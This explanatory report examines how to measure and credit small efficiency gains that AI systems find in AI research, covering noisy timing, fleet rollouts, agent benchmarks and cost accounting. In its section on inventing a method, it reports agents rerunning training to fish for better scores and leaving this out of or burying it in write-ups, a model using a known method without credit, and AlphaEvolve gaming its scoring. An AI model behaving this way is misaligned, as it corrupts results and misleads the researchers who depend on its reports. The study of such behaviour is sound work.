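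Timing whole training runs avoids this problem, but whole runs are noisy too. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. This variation is at least as large as the total saving AlphaEvolve made for Gemini. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training.

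The usual answer to noise is to repeat the measurement. A standard rule of thumb in statistics gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

runs of each version ≈ 16 × (noise ÷ gain)²

Here the noise is the standard deviation between runs. If it is 2%, detecting a 1% gain takes about 64 runs of each version, and detecting a 0.1% gain takes about 6,400. No laboratory will train a leading model 128 times to check one kernel. It can instead switch between the old and new kernels during a short run on the same machines and compare the time per training step. This includes most of the kernel's interactions with the rest of the system, but it misses rare events such as crashes, and problems that appear only at full scale.

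### Replaying past work

A company can also record real work and run it again with the change in place. Google did this in a simulator to test AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform of the same name that Meta uses to do this on real machines. The platform records user requests and sends them to a separate copy of the service running the modified code. Meta uses it to catch changes that make its services slower, but detecting a small gain is the same statistical problem as detecting a small loss.

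ServiceLab can detect a 0.01% change in the processor use of a Meta service that runs on over half a million machines, a difference equivalent to more than 50 machines. A trial takes over an hour on average, and ServiceLab runs many in parallel. Chow and colleagues ran millions of experiments to find out which machines they could treat as identical. The processor design, the operating system version and even the data centre's region mattered, while the make and speed of the memory chips mattered much less.

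Replay gives both versions the same work, so a difference in workload can't be mistaken for a difference in speed. But it can miss some effects of a change. ServiceLab blocks the test copy from writing to Meta's real databases, and by default it also drops most calls to other services in case they have side effects. Some of the code therefore never runs, and a slowdown there goes unnoticed. A scheduling simulator misses changes in demand because its recorded jobs are fixed. Engineers who notice spare capacity may submit more or larger jobs, which the new rule may handle less well.

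### Trying the change on part of the fleet

Most of Google's improvements to its basic software are worth less than 1% each, according to *How Google Does It* (Vaish and Chen, 2026). To measure them, Google typically applies a change to 1% of its machines and compares these with another 1% left unchanged. It rolls out the change in waves to limit the damage if the change is bad. Google then matches similar jobs in the two groups and compares how much useful work each did over several weeks, such as searches completed per second.

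The two groups have to contain the same mix of machines. In one case the mix differed in just two clusters, which skewed the result by 0.2–0.3%. An error that large could have accounted for over a quarter of the 0.7% that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered. Google also runs experiments in which both groups get the same software, so any difference between them must be noise. It trusts a real change only if the effect is clearly larger than that noise.

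The comparison fails if the change affects both groups. Kennelly gives the example of software that spreads requests across machines. It sends more requests to the faster machines, and the extra load hides part of their advantage. Schedulers are particularly hard to test this way because a job that the new rule keeps off one machine has to go to another, which may be in the comparison group. One solution is to divide the system into sections that don't share work. Google measured the effect of AlphaEvolve's rule after introducing it everywhere, which avoided the problem but left no unchanged group for comparison. Google DeepMind does not describe how it separated the rule's effect from that of other changes at the time.

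A rollout also works poorly within a single training run. The chips in a run work in sync, so if half of them had a faster kernel, they would spend the time saved waiting for the other half. The laboratory can compare separate runs, but it has far fewer runs than machines.

### Checking that the model is as good

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. A kernel that makes each step 1% faster saves nothing if the model then needs 1% more steps to reach the same quality. Changes that only rearrange the work, like AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, are unlikely to add steps. Less precise arithmetic is more likely to add them, and a kernel can pass a test that allows small errors in each operation even if those errors build up over a long run.

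MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, deals with this by measuring how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. A shortcut that harms learning therefore increases the measured time. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that each entrant trains the model several times, discards the fastest and slowest results and averages the others. Even so, the results for image models are uncertain by roughly ±2.5%, so the benchmark could miss a 1% gain.

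A change can also meet a single quality target while damaging abilities that the target does not test. For the largest models, a laboratory can do a short training run with each version and compare the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts unseen text). That catches most serious mistakes, but not an instability that appears only after weeks of training.

### One percent of what?

To see how much the scope of a 1% saving matters, imagine a company with 100 units of compute. It spends 6 on the final training runs of its models, 54 on experiments and other research, and 40 on serving customers. Final runs are then 10% of research compute (6 of 60 units), close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

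| Where the 1% saving applies | Units saved | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 0.06 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| All research | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Serving only | 0.4 | None | 0.4% |
| Everything | 1 | 1% | 1% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's kernels cut serving costs by 20%. A cut of that size would free 8 units at this company, more than it spends on all its final training runs.

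A gain measured on one kind of work may not carry over to another. Small experiments use matrices of different shapes from those in a final run, so the kernel's speedup and its share of the time both differ. Wongpanich and colleagues warn that a compiler change that speeds up one job can slow down another. They measured the effect of one such change on each of the 150 top workloads on Google's AI chips, which is a much better guide to the fleet than a single model would be.

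Scope also makes Google DeepMind's 1% and 0.7% savings hard to compare. The announcement leaves unclear whether the 1% off Gemini's training time covers experiments as well as final runs. If all computing were interchangeable, the 0.7% would be the larger saving as long as training Gemini took less than 70% of Google's total computing, which it almost certainly did. But the scheduling rule behind the 0.7% recovers ordinary processors and memory, while the faster kernel behind the 1% frees time on AI chips, so a laboratory short of AI chips might prefer the kernel's saving even if it is smaller.

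## What can AI systems improve when they are tested under controlled conditions?

Companies choose which of their deployed gains to publish. In a controlled test, researchers set the task in advance and report what each AI system achieves, even if that is nothing. They can also compare the AI systems with people on the same task, although few tests do this well.

### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as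 fast.

The human figure covers a working day at most. A 52x speedup equals almost three successive 4x speedups, so a researcher who kept up that pace would need between 11 and 23 hours. The real time is probably longer, because the easiest speedups usually come first, but Anthropic gives no figure for people who work on the code for a week.

Speedup factors also make late improvements look large. If the original code took 100 minutes, the human version would take 25 minutes and Mythos Preview's version would take just under 2. The human version would save 75 minutes, and Mythos Preview's would save only about 23 minutes more than that.

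Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. The company suggests comparing models with each other and with the human instead, which is informative because the test has stayed the same. Claude was at first slightly worse than a researcher given a few hours, and 11 months later it was far better.

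*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested people on a similar task with AI help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This number is much smaller than 52 partly because it measures the researcher's time rather than the speed of the code. No group worked without AI, so the pilot did not measure how much Opus 4.6 itself helped.

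### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder target because people have been tuning it since May 2024. It is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Training ends when the model's validation loss (its prediction error on text kept out of training) falls to 3.28. Every record comes with its date and code, so the contest is also a log of small gains.

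By April 2026, 82 records had cut training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a speedup of about 33 times. The first 18 or so records made training about 14 times as fast, or roughly 16% per record. The other 64, which began in January 2025, made it another 2.3 times as fast, or about 1.3% per record, and none of them saved more than 8%.

AI agents share credit with people for four records from late 2025 and early 2026. One agent combined several operations into a single kernel, and another improved a kernel's use of memory. A third, called Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. None of the four records introduced a deep new idea, but they look much like the human records of the same period. The log contains only successes, so nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computing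 the agents used or how closely people guided them.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* mentions that METR has tested agents on the speedrun more systematically. METR gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including GPU time, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5% and 1%, respectively. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the final versions again. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's saving and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the other changes worked only because they were fitted closely to the exact target loss.

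These savings are about the size of one human record. Two of the contest's most prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, with most of the work going into ideas that failed. Including estimates for other records, human effort costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time, at $150 an hour. Opus 4.8 kept up with this rate until its costs reached about $3,300, after which a person would have cost less for the same improvement.

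The break-even point is very uncertain. It drops to about $120 if a person can find a 1% saving for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if a person needs $10,000. The human estimate also leaves out GPU time, which made up most of the agents' costs.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, got more impressive results in August 2026 from a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. It tested 18 models, most of them several times, for 153 runs in total. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The starting code needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Fable 5 reduced the count to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, the Chinese model Kimi K3 closed 52% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

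The starting point explains much of the difference from METR's result. Prime Intellect's agents began with code that people had already improved by 21%, and knew that a better method existed, though not what it was. METR's agents had to improve on the best code anyone had published by March 2026. Counting steps also leaves out any increase in the time each step takes. On NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology that Prime Intellect cites, agents with 2.7 days and no internet recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

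Even Fable 5's progress slowed. It removed 280 steps in the first 24 hours, then took over seven more days to remove another 284.

According to Prime Intellect, the models proposed similar ideas, none fundamentally new, and differed mainly in how well they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a crash in their own code. The best models repeated borderline experiments and returned to old ideas whenever the recipe changed. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had helped it set an earlier record because a later change had made them useless. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

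Luck affects the ranking of the models. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. The gains themselves are probably real, since a new record had to beat the target loss by a margin when averaged across eight training runs.

The agents could not look anything up, but they had learned from the research literature during training, and Prime Intellect found that all the winning ingredients resembled published methods. Borrowed ideas can still be useful. In an image-recognition speedrun, Claude Fable set a record by starting with small images and enlarging them as training went on. This method was common in contests on a larger image collection, but nobody had used it in this speedrun.

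Gains on a model this small may not carry over to leading models, which are thousands of times as large, though some do. The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters at each step), which cut training time by 21%. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon. A person invented it, and none of the AI entries has yet had a comparable influence.

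### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested whether an agent's small gains add up and carry over to a larger model. His autoresearch program, released in early 2026, lets an AI agent edit the code that trains a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model briefly, checks whether the validation score has improved and repeats. According to Fortune (2026), the essential parts of this setup are a measure the agent can optimise and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

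Karpathy left an agent to tune nanochat, a small language model project, for about two days on a 12-layer model. Towards AI reports that the agent found around 20 changes that also worked on a 24-layer model. The gains added up when the changes were combined, cutting the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a saving of 11%, or an average of about 0.6% per change.

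Karpathy measured the total improvement on a larger model than the one the agent had tuned, which is better evidence than a score on the original task. But the larger model had only 24 layers, which is tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory, and the result comes from a single project.

Some critics said Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, an older kind of automated search that also runs experiments in a loop. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and other companies have used it for years. If an ordinary search would have found the same 20 changes, the language model deserves little credit for them. However, AutoML usually chooses among options that people have listed in advance, while a language model can rewrite any part of the code.

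### Inventing a method

The agents in all these tests knew which number they had to improve. Anthropic gave Claude agents more freedom in working on the AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score was how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

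The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did more than adjust settings. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to match a real invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a training technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave a strong existing method to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, and asked them to develop a better one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

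On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Epoch AI's researchers had to find these reruns and exclude the scores, so checking the agents' work took up some of the human time the agents had saved.

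Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by using a partial version of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The agents were therefore held back by trouble making a known idea work as well as by a lack of ideas.

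Epoch AI set a high bar by choosing an invention that had succeeded. Most research ideas fail, and nobody gave human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours to see how many would invent something as good as SDPO. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, although it still came first in Prime Intellect's test. Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*.

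Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a task with no score to improve. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write its own paper on each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

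The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the researchers had to step in only for problems such as a bug in the agent software. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to do next. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

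Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first agent software caused them. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team published the reviews so that others can judge.

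Later models have not obviously closed this gap. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests of public models. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models continued to improve quickly on tasks that a computer can check.

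### From a test score to a production system

| Task | AI's budget | Human comparison | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up code that trains a small model | Not stated | 4x in four to eight hours | 52x |
| Close the gap in weak-to-strong supervision | 800 agent-hours, $18,000 | 23% in about a week | 97% |
| Reduce NanoGPT training steps from a beatable baseline | Eight GPUs for more than eight days | 21% fewer steps | 17% fewer steps |
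| Tune nanochat | About two days | None | 11% less training time |
| Reduce NanoGPT training time from record 78 | Up to five days and $10,000 | 1% for roughly $2,500 | 1.5% less training time |
| Match a recent training method | 3,000 GPU-hours | The published method (100%) | 15% of its gain |
| Answer an open research question | Six days, $3,000 and GPUs | Papers submitted to NeurIPS | Rejected, 2 out of 6 |

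Mythos Preview's 52x and Opus 4.8's 1.5% both come from making a small model train faster. The models and the rules differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably the starting code, because people had already made the speedrun more than 30 times as fast. The code that trains a leading model is also heavily tuned, and the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in training Gemini is close to what agents gained when they started from record 78.

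The hardware also limits what tuning can do. If a training run already uses 40% of its chips' theoretical peak, perfect code could run the same calculations at most 2.5 times as fast. To go further, a laboratory has to reach the same quality with fewer or less demanding calculations, which often takes a new method.

Feedback is slower in production too. An agent can finish a speedrun attempt in under two minutes and try hundreds of variations in a day. A laboratory's final training run takes weeks or months, so an agent has to test changes on smaller runs, and the gains may not carry over.

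How much these limits matter depends on how much of AI research consists of improving a clear score. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. If only a small part does, agents that only tune could speed up most of the work, but if a large part does, progress will still depend on how fast human researchers work.

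The speedrun's history offers some support for Anthropic's view. Techniques that contestants took directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast over the first 77 records. Adapted techniques contributed another factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of only 1.6. But someone had to invent the borrowed techniques first, and the contest's log leaves out most of that work.

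## How much of a gain is due to the AI?

An AI system's contribution to a gain is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the AI. Engineers would often have found the same improvement later. If they would have found a 1% saving six months after the AI did, the AI contributed six months of that saving, not a permanent 1%.

### What it is worth to find a gain early

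For a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training, a 1% saving is worth $10 million a year, so having it six months early is worth $5 million before costs. The AI's contribution would be larger if others would have taken longer to find the saving, but it is limited because new chips eventually make a kernel obsolete. If that happens after 15 months, even a saving that nobody else would ever have found is worth only $12.5 million.

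The alternative to the AI may be another piece of software, as with the TPU circuit, where design tools found the same redundancy as AlphaEvolve. For data-centre scheduling, Google DeepMind could have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule because the rule performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, but Google DeepMind does not report how much the neural network would have recovered. If the neural network would have recovered 0.5%, AlphaEvolve's contribution is the remaining 0.2% and the convenience of readable code.

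Public records give some idea of how quickly people find such gains unaided. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines seven long-running records of progress in optimisation, including the NanoGPT speedrun. If AI were finding many gains that people would have missed for years, progress should have sped up, but METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven. Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning problems, became about 1.4 times as fast over four annual releases, and the company didn't credit AI in any of the announcements. The chess engine Stockfish has improved steadily since 2013, and its developers credit a language model in only one change, a 0.6% speedup.

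This suggests that where many people are already searching, an AI's lead over them is often short. The lead may be much longer on components that nobody has time to work on. METR also thinks it plausible that laboratories are finding efficiency gains faster and keeping them secret, in which case the public records would not include those gains.

### Subtracting the costs

A search uses model calls and computing time, and people have to write the evaluator, check the winning program and put it into use. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model calls. Suppose the laboratory's search tries 5,000 candidates, and each needs one $2 call and 20 chip-hours of testing. At $2 per chip-hour, the calls cost $10,000 and the testing costs $200,000. Four weeks of an engineer's time, at $10,000 a week, bring the total to $250,000. If one search in four finds something worth using, each success costs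 $1 million on average.

| When engineers would have found the gain | Saving due to the AI | Saving after costs |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | $0 | −$1 million |
| One month later | $0.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| Six months later | $5 million | $4 million |
| Never (kernel obsolete after 15 months) | $12.5 million | $11.5 million |

These prices are invented, but they show how much the laboratory's return depends on the delay. The laboratory loses money unless the AI is at least five weeks ahead of the engineers. Even with a six-month lead and the same costs, a laboratory that spends less than $200 million a year on training would lose money on a 1% gain.

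The time people spend working with the AI is easy to underestimate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. They usually started with short runs, saw what went wrong, changed the instructions or the scoring, and tried again before committing to a run of several days. AlphaEvolve often raised its score without solving the problem. In one case it created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. One user said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

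Kernels are usually easier to score than open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule probably needed little human checking, though its attention kernel needed more.

### Engineers who can do something else

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve also saved kernel engineers weeks or months of work. Suppose an engineer at the imaginary laboratory would have needed 16 weeks to find the gain by hand. That work would have cost $160,000, little compared with $5 million. The laboratory also spent four weeks of engineering time on each of its four searches, or 16 weeks in total, so it saved no time unless engineers working by hand would also have spent time on failed attempts.

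How engineers use any time they gain can matter far more than their pay. If they use 16 weeks to bring forward another 1% saving by six months, those weeks are worth another $5 million, but the weeks are worth nothing if they go to an idea that fails. Google DeepMind writes that kernel engineers can now turn to more strategic problems, but it gives no example of what they have achieved.

A laboratory also can't claim both that a gain would have come much later without the AI and that the AI saved a lot of labour on it. If an engineer was about to start on the kernel, the AI saves the full 16 weeks of the engineer's time, but the laboratory would have had the gain 16 weeks later anyway, so having it early is worth about $3 million. If nobody was going to work on the kernel, the gain is worth more, but the AI saves no labour.

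Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The API is the interface through which other software uses Anthropic's models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that nobody would have done without Claude, so Claude did not save anyone four years. Its contribution is the drop in errors, and Anthropic does not put a value on that.

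### When people and AI both contribute

The people who choose AlphaEvolve's targets and write its scoring functions also affect the size of the gain. Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces of code where a speedup will have the most impact. If the team had picked a kernel that took up 0.5% of Gemini's training time instead of about 5%, the same 23% speedup would have cut training time by only about 0.1%.

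The score guides AlphaEvolve's search. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, one mathematician's search stalled because the score gave credit only for complete solutions, so the score did not show whether AlphaEvolve was getting closer. The mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team worked out how to give partial credit while still favouring complete solutions. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested the problems for many of AlphaEvolve's published results in mathematics and advised on how to formulate them.

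A natural way to divide the credit is to remove each party in turn and see how much of the gain disappears, but the shares can add up to more than 100%. In the 15-month example, the gain is worth $12.5 million. Without the AI, engineers find it six months later and the laboratory loses $5 million, or 40%. Without the people who chose the kernel and wrote the score, the search never happens and the laboratory loses the full $12.5 million, or 100%. The two shares total 140%. If the engineers could never have found the gain by hand, each party would get 100%, for a total of 200%.

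Both numbers are correct. The 40% is what the laboratory would lose by giving up the AI, which it needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it. But the laboratory can't add the two numbers together, or credit people with the other 60%. The same problem arises whenever several changes contribute to one total.

The division of labour between people and AI is also changing. AlphaEvolve now has one assistant that drafts the starting program and the evaluator from a short description, and another that looks for loopholes in the scoring. Part of the assistants' skill comes from the AlphaEvolve team, which wrote what it had learned into their instructions. METR similarly warns that when a discovery is made with a simple, generic prompt, people can overlook the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

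### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's engineers use Claude for most of their coding and find the results good enough to keep, but it does not mean that Claude is responsible for 80% of Anthropic's progress.

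The share of code written by AI depends on which code a company counts. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. Other software generated some of the rest, so people typed less than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier 90% claim and estimated that AI was writing about 50% of merged code, but perhaps close to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran only once. Other companies report lower shares. Chan and colleagues give 50% of new code for Google, and Fortune (2026) reports about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025.

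Even a perfect count of the lines an AI wrote would not show what engineers would have produced without it. Suppose engineers used to write 100 lines a day. They might now write 20 and leave 80 to the AI, which gives the same software in less time. Or they might still write all 100 while the AI adds 400 lines of charts and tools that nobody would have missed. The AI's share is 80% in both cases, but the value of its contribution is very different.

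Lines of code also vary widely in value. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is seven lines long and recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By contrast, Kwa (2026) describes colleagues at METR using AI to generate tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

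Labels can also understate what AI does. The number of published security flaws in the Firefox browser rose from 210 in all of 2025 to 342 by early August 2026, according to METR, but AI was credited in only 37 of the 342. Either AI helped find many of the others too, or something else caused most of the increase.

METR has separately estimated that AI caused about 80% of an acceleration in the pace of progress at Anthropic. That figure does not measure how much of the code AI wrote.

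### Finding out what would have happened

A laboratory cannot observe how its research would have gone without AI, but experiments can approximate this. The most direct experiment gives the same problem to a team with AI and a team without it, and runs until the second team catches up. The time it takes to catch up is the delay needed for the calculation. Anthropic's test on supervising strong models, in which agents did far better than two researchers, came fairly close to this design. But the researchers worked for only about a week, so nobody knows how long they would have needed to match the agents, or whether they ever would have. Such tests are also expensive because the laboratory pays for the same work twice. Chan and colleagues say that randomised comparisons of people and AI take significantly more effort than staff surveys or tests of AI systems alone.

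A cheaper method is to withhold AI from a random selection of tasks and compare how long tasks take with and without it. METR (2026) tried this with 57 software developers and more than 800 tasks, but found it increasingly hard. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR believes its estimate of the benefit is probably too low.

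Setting fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own. METR is also considering a design in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. This could deter even more of the keenest AI users, and it makes real effects harder to detect. A laboratory has an advantage because it can assign work to its own staff, though it would have to accept slower progress on some of that work.

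In a staggered rollout, the laboratory gives a new AI tool to its teams in random order and compares those that have it with those still waiting, so no one has to give up AI they already use. This works best for results that stay within a team. If a team with the tool writes a faster kernel and everyone adopts it, the waiting teams speed up too, and the comparison misses part of the AI's effect. Most laboratories also have too few teams to detect a small difference reliably.

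Forecasts take the least effort. Engineers write down how large a gain they would expect to find in a component and how long it would take them to find it. They have to do this before seeing the AI's result, because a seven-line rule can look obvious to anyone who has already read it.

The forecasts may still be far off. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long people would have needed for work that coding agents did, and compared its estimates with people's. In a sample of only 34, the two differed on average by a factor of two to three. If engineers expect to need six months but could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true delay is between two and 18 months, and the AI's contribution in the example is between $1.7 million and the full $12.5 million. The laboratory can check its engineers' accuracy by not using AI on a random sample of components and comparing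 their forecasts with what they then find.

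## How do many small gains add up?

Gains in separate parts of the same training run are the easiest to add up. Suppose engineers speed up three components that run one after another. Each saving is the component's share of the run multiplied by the cut in its time:

| Component's share of the run | Cut in its time | Saving on the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
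| 5% | 23% | 1.15% |
| | Total | 4.65% |

The 5% cut saves more than the 23% cut because it applies to a much larger component. We can add the savings because each is a percentage of the same original run. If the team instead measures each change against the run just before that change, the second saving becomes 2.03% and the third 1.19%. The team then has to multiply the fractions of the run that remain after each change (0.985 × 0.9797 × 0.9881 = 0.9535) to get the same total saving of 4.65%.

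Successive cuts to the same component multiply. A 20% cut leaves 80% of the component's time, and a further 10% cut applies only to that 80%, leaving 72%, so the total saving is 28%, not 30%. The difference hardly matters for a few small gains, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) treats addition as a reasonable approximation when totalling the results of many experiments at Meta. But twenty successive 1% cuts save 18.2%, not 20%.

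This arithmetic assumes that each change works as well alongside the others as it did alone. That seems to have been roughly true of the 20 or so changes from Karpathy's nanochat experiment. The agent selected them from about 700 it tried, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

A total gain can also be more reliable than the individual gains. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes nine AI agents that worked on the nanochat code and found seven successive improvements that together lowered the model's prediction error by 0.017 bits per byte. The first, a smaller batch size that let the model update about twice as often in the same five minutes, accounted for 0.009. The other six averaged 0.0013 each, barely more than the 0.001 by which results varied between random starting points. The total is much larger than that variation, but some of the six may have contributed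 nothing.

### Weighting each gain by its share of the cost

Economists face the same problem when they add up productivity gains across industries. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, considered economies in which some industries' products are inputs to others. Hulten's theorem gives the effect of small improvements on the whole economy:

growth in total productivity ≈ sum of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth in industry's productivity)

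For an AI laboratory, the weight is a component's share of total cost. Suppose, for illustration, that training Gemini takes 10% of Google's computing budget. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time then saves 0.1% of the budget. If the scheduling rule's 0.7% saving applies to the whole budget, the two gains together save about 0.8%, not the 1.7% given by adding them unweighted.

The weights can add up to more than 100%. Steel that goes into a car counts towards the steelmaker's sales and again in the price of the car. Similarly, a scheduler affects every chip-hour in a training run, including those spent running the matrix multiplication kernel, so the scheduler could have a weight of 100% and the kernel 5%.

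The theorem surprisingly leaves out how easily the laboratory could replace one input with another. It can do so because it assumes that the laboratory already divides its budget in the best way, so moving a dollar from chips to storage would gain nothing. After a small improvement, rearranging the budget still gains almost nothing, and only the direct saving matters. In Hulten's economy, perfect competition ensures that resources are allocated efficiently. A laboratory with idle chips or the wrong mix of machines doesn't meet the assumption, so a component's cost share may be a poor guide to the value of improving it.

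The theorem also holds only for small changes, because large ones alter the weights. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends it to large changes, for which substitution between inputs and the links between producers do matter.

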